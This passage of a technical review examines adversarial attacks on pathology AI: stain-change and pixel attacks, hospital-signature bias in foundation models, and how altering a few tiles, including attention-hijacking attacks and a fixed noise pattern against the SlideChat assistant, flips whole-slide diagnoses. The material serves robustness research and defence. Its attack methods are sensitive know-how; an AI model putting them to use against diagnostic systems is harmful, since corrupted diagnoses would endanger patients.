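If the attacker changes the image file before normalisation, normalisation alters the perturbation but does not reliably weaken it. Suppose the attacker raises the green value of the purple pixel from 49 to 51, and that changing one pixel does not affect the slide's estimated stain colours. After normalisation, the pixel's green value is about 2.4 grey levels higher than it would have been without the attack, its blue value 2.0 higher and its red value 0.4 higher. The perturbation has spread to all three channels and grown slightly, mainly because the method amplified this slide's weak eosin.

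Stain normalisation removes part of a perturbation. It represents each pixel's three colour values with two stain amounts, so it discards any change that no mixture of the two dyes could produce. An attacker who knows this can use only changes that the dyes could produce, or compute the gradient through the normalisation step, as Wang and colleagues did with their low-pass filter.

The method works best on uniform stain changes. If a laboratory or an attacker increases all the haematoxylin on a slide by 20%, the stain's 99th percentile also rises by 20%, and the rescaling cancels the change. The method cannot undo a change that varies across the slide, such as stronger haematoxylin only in the nuclei of a tumour.

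### Average shift and worst case

A test on slides from several hospitals measures average-case robustness, or how well a network does on the stain differences that happen to occur. An attack measures the worst case. Let T(x; φ) be tile x after a stain change with parameters φ, and let φ₀ be the parameters that leave it unchanged. The two tests then measure

average case: the mean of L(θ, T(x; φₖ), y) over laboratories k

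worst case: the maximum of L(θ, T(x; φ), y) over all φ with d(φ, φ₀) ≤ ε

where d is the distance between two sets of parameters and ε is the budget. Suppose a network misses tumours only when haematoxylin is 15% weak and eosin 10% strong at once. If one laboratory in fifty stains this way, the average barely suffers, but a worst-case search with a sufficient budget finds the combination every time.

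In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) propose a controlled form of the average-case test. They simulate stain changes towards measured staining conditions, so that evaluators can trace a loss of performance to a particular property of the stain.

REET, the 2022 toolbox from Foote and colleagues, searches for the most harmful φ either by projected gradient descent on the parameters or by a random search that does not need the network's weights. The same search works for blur, compression, brightness and other changes. Their tumour detector was very sensitive to stain changes that left the tile looking almost the same. REET can also train a network on such changes, using a form of adversarial training that saves computation by updating both the network and the perturbation from one gradient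 computation. This training greatly reduced the share of predictions that the attacks could flip and slightly raised accuracy.

A stain attack has far fewer choices than a pixel attack. If φ scales and shifts the amounts of two dyes, it contains four numbers, compared with 150,528 colour values in a 224-pixel tile. A faint pixel attack can raise the loss by about ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the gradient for colour value i. If vᵢ is the amount by which that value changes when one stain parameter rises by one unit, a small change to this parameter can raise the loss by about

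ε · |Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ|

The pixel attacker chooses the sign of every term so that they all add up, but the stain attacker has to change all the pixels together, so many terms cancel. A stain change therefore usually has to be much larger than pixel noise to cause the same harm. The two sums also depend on different properties of the gradient, so a network can be robust to one attack and not the other.

### Recolouring tests on both families

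Springenberg, Frommholz and colleagues (2022), in *From Modern CNNs to Vision Transformers*, separated the effect of colour from that of other differences between laboratories. They trained networks to distinguish cancerous from benign tissue on each of two collections of breast tissue images, IDC and BreaKHis. They tested every network on images from its own collection, the same images recoloured to resemble the other collection, and real images from the other collection.

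The group recoloured the images with CycleGANs. A CycleGAN is a pair of image generators that learns to translate between two collections without matched images. Here, one generator turns IDC colours into BreaKHis colours and the other does the reverse. The generators can change colours locally, unlike a uniform shift in hue. The group trained five CycleGANs and five copies of each classifier to average out random variation.

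The table gives the mean AUROC for six of the eleven networks. The first three are CNNs and the last three are transformers. The ResNet-50 is the BiT version.

| Network | IDC: own | IDC: recoloured | IDC: other collection | BreaKHis: own | BreaKHis: recoloured | BreaKHis: other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Inception V3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
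| ConvNeXt, Large | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| ViT, Tiny | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| ViT, Large | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Swin, Large | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

Neither CNNs nor transformers did consistently better. With the study's two hybrids excluded, recolouring lowered the performance of the IDC-trained CNNs by an average of 0.031 and that of the transformers by 0.024. Among networks trained on BreaKHis, the CNNs lost less, 0.111 compared with 0.134 for the transformers. On real images from the other collection, the CNNs were slightly ahead in both directions, by 0.045 and 0.036, but part of this lead comes from a single model, Inception V3. Springenberg and colleagues conclude that no architecture stands out as robust.

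This comparison is fairer than most because all eleven networks had the same fine-tuning and none of the transformers had been pretrained on tissue. The networks were still pretrained on different collections of ordinary photographs, and Inception V3 used the smallest. If transformers had a general robustness advantage as large as the one in the kidney study, it should have appeared here.

The difference between the two directions has at least two possible causes. The imitation of BreaKHis colours was less accurate, so the test of the IDC-trained networks may have been too easy. BreaKHis also has far fewer training images, which makes it easier for a network to rely on colours that happen to correlate with the label. A CycleGAN may also alter staining that carries diagnostic information, in which case some of the errors would come from the altered images rather than from a weakness in the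 classifier.

The group had trained the networks with random hue shifts across the whole spectrum, and uniform colour changes at test time barely harmed them, but the CycleGAN's local changes did harm them. Even good colour normalisation recovers only part of the performance a network loses on another laboratory's images. When the group recoloured BreaKHis images to look like IDC, the Large ConvNeXt trained on IDC improved on them from 0.65 to 0.74, still far below the 0.95 it reached on IDC itself.

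### Foundation models against ResNets

*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* uses the worst-case search to test twelve pathology foundation models and two ResNets against eleven kinds of change. For each kind, the test raises the budget in steps and averages the AUROC across them to give the Perturbation Performance Index, on which 1 is perfect. Each of the four tasks is a yes-or-no question about a tile, such as whether it contains tumour.

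Scores were lowest for pixel-level changes (noise, brightness and compression), at about 0.4 to 0.6. They were about 0.6 to 0.75 for stain and colour changes, and 0.8 to 1.0 for geometric changes such as blur and rotation. Each score is an average that depends on the largest budget in the sweep, so doubling the stain range, for example, would probably lower the stain score. The results therefore do not show that stain changes are inherently less harmful than noise.

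The foundation models did better than the ResNets overall, and the ResNets were especially weak under pixel and stain changes. But the foundation models were pretrained on large collections of tissue slides, while the ResNets were general-purpose baselines. The ResNets' features could not adapt to tissue because the benchmark freezes every network's weights and trains only a linear classifier. The gap therefore combines the effects of architecture and pathology pretraining.

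As in THUNDER, the transformers differed from one another. EXAONEPath, Virchow2, UNI2 and Phikon-v2 ranked highest, while Hibou and the first Phikon did poorly, as did the ResNets. Model size explained little of the difference, and the gains from larger models stopped at roughly 300 to 600 million parameters.

The colorectal tissue collection, one of the four, contains tiles that had already undergone Macenko normalisation. The stain attack on these tiles therefore came after normalisation, which could not protect against it.

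The benchmark also has an average-case test, which groups tiles by feature similarity and holds out whole groups so that the test tiles look unlike the training tiles. Mean AUROC loss ranged from 0.02 on the colorectal tiles to 0.23 on PanNuke, which covers many organs. Large and mid-sized foundation models lost about 0.07 on average, while ResNets and some smaller transformers lost up to 0.36. The same confound applies here. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* is better designed for this purpose because it includes a control with the same architecture as the foundation model but pretrained on ImageNet.

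### The hospital signature

Natural stain differences can mislead a network even when the staining on every slide looks normal to a pathologist. If most of the healthy training tiles come from one hospital, a classifier may learn to recognise that hospital's colours instead of healthy tissue.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) and found that the features of all ten strongly reflected the hospital an image came from. They also traced classification errors to images of other classes from the same hospital.

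Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the work to 20 foundation models and 34 medical centres with a benchmark called PathoROB, which *Nature Communications* published in June 2026. Its main measure, the robustness index, looks at the tiles whose features are most similar to those of a given tile:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours of the same class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same centre. The index excludes neighbours that match in both respects or in neither. If SO is 30 and OS is 20, the index is 0.6. An index of 1 means that every counted neighbour matches in biological class rather than hospital.

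The 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.69. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where part of the group works, reports that the features predicted a tile's hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier classified a clearly malignant tile as normal with high confidence because the tile came from a hospital the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

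A feature vector can contain the hospital's signature without causing errors, as long as the classifier does not use it. The risk arises when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. An attacker could then exploit this correlation by giving a tumour tile the colours of a hospital that supplied mostly healthy tissue, a change within the natural range of stain variation. PathoROB does not test such an attack.

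Colour normalisation does not remove the signature completely. Kömen and colleagues combined it with batch correction, which adjusts the features to reduce differences between centres, and performance still dropped from one centre to another. One reason may be that stain is only part of the signature. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted Phikon-v2 features of lymph node tiles from five Dutch centres. Tiles from the three centres that used the same type of scanner formed a single cluster, while the other two centres, each with its own scanner, formed separate clusters. The main clusters did not depend on whether a tile contained a metastasis.

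On these lymph node tiles, the robustness index of Phikon-v2 was 0.02, compared with 0.80 for Virchow2, which is also a vision transformer.

### Fine-tuning the signature away

Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten foundation models to make them less sensitive to scanner and stain. The robustness index rose for every model, from an average of 0.72 to 0.87, and the models also improved overall on three benchmarks of ordinary performance. Most of the improvement happened in the network's internal layers, even though the scanner and stain signature had looked like a simple offset that could be subtracted from the final features. The fine-tuned H-optimus-0 could match tiles across scanners about eight layers earlier than the original. Filiot and colleagues released two of the models but did not describe their training method, so other groups cannot reproduce it.

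*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a method called SPECTRA. It uses PLISM, a public collection of thin neighbouring slices from 46 kinds of tissue, prepared with 13 staining protocols and imaged on seven scanners, which gives 91 versions of the same 16,278 tile positions. Training takes two versions at a time and 900 positions from each. For each tile in the first version, the network has to find the tile from the same position in the second. All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so colour alone cannot identify the match, and the network has to use the tissue. SPECTRA uses the same kind of contrastive loss as HSAT, but its related tiles show matching tissue with a different stain or scanner. The full method also changes the weight of candidates from similar tissue, which made little difference.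 The network's original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only small added matrices with less than 5% as many parameters. The selected models needed just 100 to 200 updates.

The SPECTRA evaluation tested the seven models on scanners and stains left out of training. Before fine-tuning, the models found the matching tile among 256 candidates 75% to 98% of the time when only the scanner differed, and 56% to 83% when only the stain differed. After fine-tuning, they found it at least 99% of the time across scanners and at least 88% across stains. The stain test is harder partly because it compares neighbouring slices, which do not contain exactly the same cells. The robustness index reached 0.84 to 0.91, but this is somewhat optimistic because the index was also used to choose when to stop training.

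The method lowered scores in 20 of 21 comparisons on one set of TCGA tiles with 32 cancer types, by an average of 5 percentage points. The models may have lost a shortcut, since hospital and cancer type are closely linked in TCGA, or they may have lost useful biological information. The experiments cannot show which explanation is correct.

Some approaches need less computation because they leave the foundation model unchanged. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) adds terms to the final classifier's loss to penalise sensitivity to technical differences. In tests with eight foundation models and 27,042 slides, this improved robustness and accuracy. For soft tissue tumours, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (2026) reports that adding a small number of differently stained slides to the training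 data helped.

### Whether stain robustness predicts pixel robustness

Filiot and colleagues ran both PathoROB and the THUNDER pixel attack on the same ten models, so the results can be compared directly. The table shows five of the models before and after fine-tuning. The last two columns give the F1 points lost under attack.

| Model | Robustness index, before | Robustness index, after | Loss under attack, before | Loss under attack, after |
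|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 32.2 | 24.5 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 41.9 | 38.8 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 31.0 | 24.1 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 42.1 | 32.4 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 31.1 | 7.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the index was a poor predictor of how much performance a model lost under pixel attacks. Phikon and Phikon-v2 had almost the same index but losses almost 10 points apart, and H-optimus-0 lost the most of all ten models despite a fairly high index. The rank correlation between the index and the loss is −0.22, which has the expected sign but could easily be due to chance with only ten models.

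The index is also an imperfect measure of stain robustness, since it reflects scanners and every other difference between centres. Other tests can rank models differently. Phikon-v2 ranks near the bottom in PathoROB and lost more than most models to the THUNDER attack, yet *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* places it among the most robust.

Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence of a link. The loss under pixel attack shrank for all ten of Filiot and colleagues' models and for all seven SPECTRA models, although neither method trains on adversarial perturbations. With SPECTRA, it shrank by 5.9 to 8.8 points. Neither group tested why, but a possible reason is that scanners differ in sharpness and compression, so a network that learns to ignore the scanner may rely less on the fine detail that pixel attacks exploit.

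If the same property produced both kinds of robustness, the models whose index rose most should also have gained most against pixel attacks. This was roughly true with SPECTRA, where the rank correlation between the two gains is 0.79, but hardly true in the other study, where it is 0.15. In that study, Phikon-v2 had the largest rise in the index and one of the smallest gains against the attack.

Virchow2's fall from 31.1 to 7.7 also needs checking. Filiot and colleagues ran the THUNDER tests in mixed precision, which does some arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and can round very small gradients to zero. SPECTRA's developers report attacks in 32-bit precision, and their fine-tuned Virchow2 still lost 25.4 points. The two methods produce different models, so the comparison is inconclusive, but gradient masking could explain much of the difference.

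Both fine-tuning studies tested only transformers, so the link between stain robustness and pixel robustness remains untested in CNNs. Even after SPECTRA, pixel attacks lowered the models' F1 by about 30 points on average, so a good score on slides from other hospitals cannot replace a test with adversarial perturbations.

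## How attacks on tiles change whole-slide predictions

Whether an attack on tiles changes a patient's diagnosis depends on the aggregation step as well as on the tile encoder, the network that processes each tile. *WSD-MIL* (2025), a paper on slide classification, gives the whole pipeline as

ŷ = g(A(E(x₁), …, E(xₙ)))

The encoder E turns each of the n tiles into a feature vector, the aggregator A combines these vectors into a single slide vector, and the classifier g turns the slide vector into a diagnosis. Other pipelines, such as the one in the 2022 kidney and stomach study, combine tile scores instead of feature vectors.

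### Mean, maximum and attention

Let sᵢ be the score of tile i, between 0 and 1, and suppose that the software labels a slide positive if its score S is at least 0.5. With averaging, the slide score is

S = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

When the slide score is the mean of n tile scores between 0 and 1, changing one tile can shift it by at most 1/n. If 100 tiles all score 0.7, driving one of them to 0 lowers the slide score by only 0.007. To bring the slide score below 0.5, an attacker can drive 29 tiles to 0 (0.7 − 29 × 0.007 = 0.497) or lower all 100 tile scores by slightly more than 0.2 each.

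A second rule takes the highest tile score:

S = max(s₁, …, sₙ)

In multiple-instance learning, the branch of machine learning in which a label applies to a whole set of items, the standard assumption is that a slide is positive if at least one tile contains cancer. Suppose a model follows this assumption and counts a tile as cancerous when it scores 0.5 or higher. On a healthy slide where every tile scores below 0.1, an attacker can make the whole slide positive by raising one tile's score to 0.9. On a slide with 200 tumour tiles that each score 0.9, the attacker has to lower all 200 scores below 0.5, because one remaining tumour tile keeps the slide positive.

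Attention-weighted aggregation learns how much each tile should count:

S = Σᵢ aᵢsᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

A small network computes an attention score uᵢ from each tile's features, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. If 1,000 tiles have equal attention scores, each has a weight of 0.001. If an attack raises one tile's attention score by d, its weight becomes eᵈ/(eᵈ + 999), which reaches one half at d = ln 999, or about 6.9. Suppose every tile's own score was 0.7 and the attack also lowers this tile's to 0. With a weight of one half on this tile, the slide score falls from 0.7 to 0.35. Even d = 6 would bring it just below 0.5.

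In practice, slide classifiers usually apply the weights to tile feature vectors instead of scores. According to *DARE* (2026), most existing slide classifiers are attention-based, and foundation models are the main source of tile features. Unlike scores, features aren't limited to the range 0 to 1, so a tile with extreme features can influence the slide prediction more than its weight suggests.

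The aggregation rule also affects how much a robust encoder helps. In the kidney study, the strongest of the three small PGD attacks changed 50% of the ResNet's tile predictions and 14% of the transformer's. If a slide's result changed once 29% of its tiles did, an attack with these rates would change the result for the ResNet but not for the transformer. If one changed tile were enough and the attacker could try 100, the transformer's large advantage on single tiles would nearly disappear. Even the weakest attack, which changed only 2.2% of the transformer's predictions, would have a 1 − 0.978¹⁰⁰ = 89% chance of succeeding against the transformer if the tiles were independent, compared with almost 100% against the ResNet.

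### Why averaging does not cancel an attack

Averaging tile scores reduces random errors. If each of 100 scores is off by about 0.2 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel, and the mean is off by about 0.2/√100 = 0.02. But an attack that lowers every score by 0.2 lowers the mean by 0.2, however many tiles the slide has.

Averaging tile predictions did not protect the ResNet that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested on stomach cancer. PGD pushed the predictions for each patient's tiles away from the correct label, so the errors did not cancel out, and the model's AUROC fell to 0.000.

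Averaging may have made the reversal more complete. Suppose that, under attack, tiles from patients with diffuse cancer have a mean score of 0.4 for the diffuse subtype, tiles from patients with intestinal cancer have a mean of 0.6, and the scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. If we compare one tile from each group, the diffuse tile scores higher in about 32% of pairs, which is an AUROC of 0.32. Averaging 100 independent tiles per patient shrinks the standard deviation to 0.03 but leaves the gap of 0.2 between the groups. The patient with diffuse cancer then scores lower in almost every pair, and the AUROC rounds to 0.000. Tiles from the same patient resemble each other, so real averages vary more than this, but averaging would still push the AUROC further below 0.5.

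### Attacks that redirect attention

When a pipeline weights tiles by attention, an attacker can target a few influential ones. Yao attacked CLAM, which combines a ResNet-50 encoder with attention-weighted aggregation, on slides of two lung cancer types. The attack finds the tiles with the highest attention scores for the target class and takes one FGSM step on only those tiles. Changing fewer than 20 tiles per slide, out of an average of 13,255, by 3 grey levels substantially reduced accuracy. If the pipeline had averaged tile scores instead, changing 20 tiles could have shifted the slide score by at most 0.0015.

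In most of the successful attacks, one or several altered tiles ended up with extremely high attention, which Yao calls attention hijacking. Beyond a certain strength, perturbations worked less well because the altered tiles lost attention. Yao also tested a second step that moves the attention scores back towards their original values, which makes the attack harder to notice in the attention maps developers use to check such models.

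Yao then tried adversarial training, first on the aggregator alone, using features from attacked tiles, and then on the aggregator and the ResNet together. Both restored accuracy under attack to the level on clean slides. Training only the aggregator would be attractive for foundation models, whose encoders are expensive to retrain. However, the encoder can turn a small change in the image into a large change in the features, so the perturbations that reach the aggregator have no small, known limit. Yao therefore considers the theoretical basis for this defence weak.

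*Interpreting Vulnerabilities of Multi-Instance Learning to Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) compared five multiple-instance networks, though on ordinary images and video, not tissue. In one test, a set of handwritten digits was positive if it contained a 9. The researchers computed a perturbation for each set and added it to every image in the set. Before the attack, the networks classified 95% to 97% of the sets correctly. The perturbations lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points for ABMIL, a widely used attention method, and by 50 points for a variant of it, while random noise lowered it by only 4 to 10 points across the five networks.

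All five networks used the same kind of convolutional encoder for images, so how they combined the images seems to have made a large difference. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because each network's encoder was trained together with its aggregator. The perturbations were also large, at the upper limit that Zhang and colleagues recommend for images.

ABMIL gave most images an attention weight close to zero, so one version of the attack used only the gradient for the image with the most attention. On the digits, this version was less effective against every network than averaging the gradients over the set. The low-attention images evidently matter to an attacker, perhaps because a perturbation can raise their attention weights.

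Zhang and colleagues also found that a perturbation made for one of these networks often made the others misclassify too, so keeping the aggregator secret may offer limited protection. On several datasets, two older methods that classify a set by its distance from reference sets lost much less accuracy than the other older methods. This may be because adding the same change to every item barely altered those distances.

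### Altering one tile per slide

Liu and colleagues attacked CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN, three foundation models that include a pretrained aggregator and produce one feature vector per slide. They assumed that the attacker has the weights of the encoder and aggregator but does not know which diagnosis a hospital will make from the vector. The attack therefore needs no labels. If z is the slide's original vector and ẑ the vector after the attack, it solves

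maximise MSE(ẑ, z), changing only K of the N tiles, each pixel value by at most ε

where MSE is the mean squared difference. Before any change, ẑ equals z and the gradient is zero, so a gradient attack needs a slightly altered tile to start from. The group adapted four attacks to this objective: single-step FGSM, the multi-step methods BIM and MIM, and Carlini-Wagner, which balances damage against the size of the perturbation.

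In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues altered one randomly chosen tile per slide, about 0.1% of the slide's tiles, by at most 4 grey levels. They sampled 300 slides for each of six tasks and repeated the attack four times. They evaluated each slide with a classifier not trained on it. The table gives accuracy before and after FGSM.

| Task | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor status | 87.6% → 87.5% | 83.3% → 57.1% | 85.6% → 80.2% |
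| Kidney cancer subtype | 96.4% → 93.6% | 90.0% → 44.4% | 94.5% → 79.1% |
| Lung cancer subtype | 93.1% → 92.3% | 93.1% → 54.5% | 96.2% → 85.3% |
| Lymph node metastases | 84.3% → 51.3% | 95.3% → 45.4% | 98.3% → 41.8% |
| Brain tumour type (12 classes) | 90.6% → 86.0% | 89.9% → 28.3% | 95.9% → 66.6% |
| IDH mutation in brain tumours | 91.1% → 89.6% | 88.6% → 51.5% | 92.0% → 84.5% |

Half of the 18 drops in the table are larger than 20 percentage points, although the abstract reports drops of "up to 20%". PRISM dropped 62 points on brain tumour types, and TITAN dropped 57 on metastases. If the models had simply averaged tile scores, attacking one tile in a thousand could hardly have changed any diagnosis.

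These results may still underestimate the danger. FGSM damaged PRISM more than the other three attacks did on all six tasks, so the multi-step attacks were probably poorly tuned. The tiles were also chosen at random, whereas Yao chose the most influential ones.

The budget for MIM is uncertain because the main results, supposedly for 4 grey levels, are identical to the results for 16 grey levels in a separate experiment on kidney cancer and metastases. There is no second set of FGSM results to check the first against.

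Liu and colleagues then used MIM to alter more tiles. The next table gives accuracy on the kidney cancer task when the attack optimised all the chosen tiles together.

| Tiles altered | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% | 90.0% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 94.2% | 56.7% | 79.7% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 45.4% | 65.3% |
| 4 | 78.0% | 34.0% | 44.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 33.7% | 26.8% |

CHIEF lost almost no accuracy with one altered tile but lost 25 points with eight. Raising the perturbation budget on a single tile had much less effect. When it rose from 4 to 64 grey levels, TITAN's accuracy fell only from 81.7% to 76.4%, and CHIEF's stayed at about 90%. A test that alters only one tile per slide can therefore greatly overstate a model's robustness, even if the perturbation is strong.

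### Normal slides and tumour slides

Under the maximum rule, turning a healthy slide positive should be easier than hiding a tumour. Liu and colleagues tested for this difference on lymph node slides that a model had classified correctly. They attacked 16 random tiles from each slide, one at a time. Attacks on normal slides succeeded more often than attacks on tumour slides.

Under the FGSM attack, TITAN's accuracy was 41.8%, close to what it would be if the model labelled every slide as tumour. Of the 399 slides in the collection, 160 contain tumour and 239 are normal, so labelling them all as tumour would give an accuracy of about 40%.

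But altering a normal tile on a tumour slide sometimes made a model classify the slide as normal, so the three models do not simply follow the maximum rule. Under that rule, the slide would still be classified as tumour because the tumour tiles keep their high scores. With attention, the altered normal tile can take weight away from the tumour tiles.

The asymmetry may also come from the attack and the classifier instead of the aggregator. The attack moves the slide vector away from its original value without aiming for either class. If the classifier tends to label unusual vectors as tumour, predictions for normal slides will change more often whatever the aggregation rule. Attacks aimed at each class would show whether hiding a tumour is really harder than causing a false alarm. This matters because a missed metastasis is usually more dangerous.

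### What the ranking of the three models can show

Liu and colleagues rank CHIEF as the most robust model, followed by TITAN and then PRISM. TITAN lost more than PRISM on metastases, but the order holds for the other five tasks in the FGSM results. The models differ in almost every component:

| Model | Tile encoder | Encoder weights | Aggregator weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | CTransPath, convolutional layers and a Swin transformer | 28 million | 1.2 million |
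| TITAN | CONCH 1.5, vision transformer | 306 million | 159 million |
| PRISM | Virchow, vision transformer | 631 million | 558 million |

CHIEF, the most robust of the three models, has a hybrid encoder, while the other two have plain vision transformers. This is the opposite of what the 2022 recommendation would suggest. It does not show that convolution helps, though, because CHIEF also has by far the smallest encoder and aggregator, and the three models' pretraining differed.

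Liu and colleagues suspect that larger models are more vulnerable because they can have more complex decision boundaries and steeper gradients. Vulnerability increases with size across the three models tested, but with only three, this order would occur by chance one time in six. Encoder size and aggregator size also increase together, so the ranking cannot separate their effects.

In the THUNDER benchmark, CONCH 1.5 was much more vulnerable than Virchow at the middle attack budget. But on most tasks, TITAN, which uses CONCH 1.5, withstood the slide attack better than PRISM, which uses Virchow. The aggregators may explain this reversal, although the two studies also used different attack budgets and objectives.

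The ranking can change again with natural variation. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test of four slide-level encoders, including PRISM, on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. The features of all four identified a biopsy's centre almost perfectly, but only PRISM's reflected biology more strongly than the centre. PRISM, the most vulnerable model in the adversarial test, was the best of the four in this one. On a larger set of biopsies with finer diagnostic labels, every model's features reflected the centre more strongly than biology.

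### One pattern on every tile

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues altered all of a slide's tiles. They attacked SlideChat, an assistant that answers written questions about a slide. SlideChat encodes the tiles with CONCH and passes the features and the question to a language model. Wang and colleagues computed a UTAP pattern on CONCH and added this fixed noise to every tile before SlideChat processed it.

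Accuracy on oestrogen receptor status fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, and on progesterone receptor status from 70.4% to 61.2%. Across all slide-level tasks, it fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that aggregation does not smooth out the effects of attacks on the tiles.

Their tile experiments suggest why. In UNI2-h, the pattern moved the features of different tissues into one tight cluster. If it does the same in CONCH, the features of different tiles all shift towards the same place, and combining the tiles cannot cancel the errors.

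Wang and colleagues also write that the disruptions "accumulate", but an overall loss of 5 points does not show this. The attack caused a larger loss on oestrogen receptor status and clearly changed many answers, but it may not have destroyed a reliable diagnostic ability. Most breast cancers have this receptor, and 600 of the 779 slides that Liu and colleagues used for the same question were positive for it. A model that always answered "positive" would be right on 77% of those slides. If SlideChat's test slides had a similar mix, its accuracy before the attack was hardly better than that.

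### Graph-based aggregation

A graph-based aggregator links each tile to several others, usually its neighbours in the tissue. Each layer then replaces a tile's features with a mixture of its own and those of the linked tiles. If every tile has five mutual links and the layer mixes all six feature vectors equally, a change to one tile is split equally among that tile and its five neighbours. The altered tile stands out less, which may make attention hijacking harder. But the total change across the slide stays the same, so a mean taken directly after this step would shift just as much as without the graph.

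*Adversary-Robust Graph-Based Learning of WSIs* (Heidari Gheshlaghi, Aryal and colleagues, 2024) tests graph networks on prostate biopsies in five cancer grades. Its proposed method takes CTransPath features, passes them through a graph network and a module meant to remove noise, and classifies the result with a transformer. The paper compares this method with two simpler graph networks and a vision transformer that works on tiles.

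One attack changed the pixels of a slide's tiles with FGSM, and another added or removed links in the graph. The table gives accuracy with half of the slides or half of the graphs altered.

| Method | No attack | Altered pixels | Altered links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.3% | 77.9% | 78.1% |
| Graph network | 76.9% | 73.8% | 73.4% |
| Graph attention network | 77.2% | 74.3% | 74.5% |
| Vision transformer on tiles | 79.2% | 76.1% | not tested |

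The full method was the most accurate in every column, but it also led before the attack. When pixels were altered, its accuracy fell by 3.5 points, slightly more than for each of the other three. Its lead under attack therefore reflects its higher starting accuracy, not greater resistance.

The pixel attack was also weak. Heidari Gheshlaghi and colleagues computed it on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, so the perturbation had to transfer to another encoder and another task. The full method lost 2.7 points when they altered 10% of the slides, almost as much as when they altered 50%. If the loss came only from errors on altered slides, it should have been about five times as large at 50%. The group also trained the networks on altered slides, so some of the loss may come from the training. The small drops are therefore poor evidence that graph aggregation makes a pipeline robust.

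### Separating the encoder from the aggregator

None of these studies varies the tile encoder and the aggregator independently. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues varied the encoder but always averaged the tile scores. Zhang and colleagues varied the aggregator but used one kind of convolutional encoder for images. Liu and colleagues tested three fixed pairs and list their failure to separate the two components as a limitation. It is therefore unknown whether the transformer's advantage with averaged tile scores would hold in a pipeline that aggregates tiles with attention.

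A direct test would pair each of two encoders, a CNN and a vision transformer pretrained on the same tissue, with mean, maximum and attention-weighted aggregation. For each of the six combinations, researchers would attack slides at 1 to 8 grey levels and record the smallest number of altered tiles that changes the diagnosis. They should choose tiles both by influence and at random, and count missed tumours separately from false alarms. Training the attention networks can take little compute, since they can be trained on stored features and CHIEF's aggregator has only 1.2 million weights. If the transformer required more altered tiles under all three aggregation rules, its advantage would carry over to whole slides. If the number of tiles depended mainly on the aggregation rule, changing the aggregator would protect patients more than changing the encoder.
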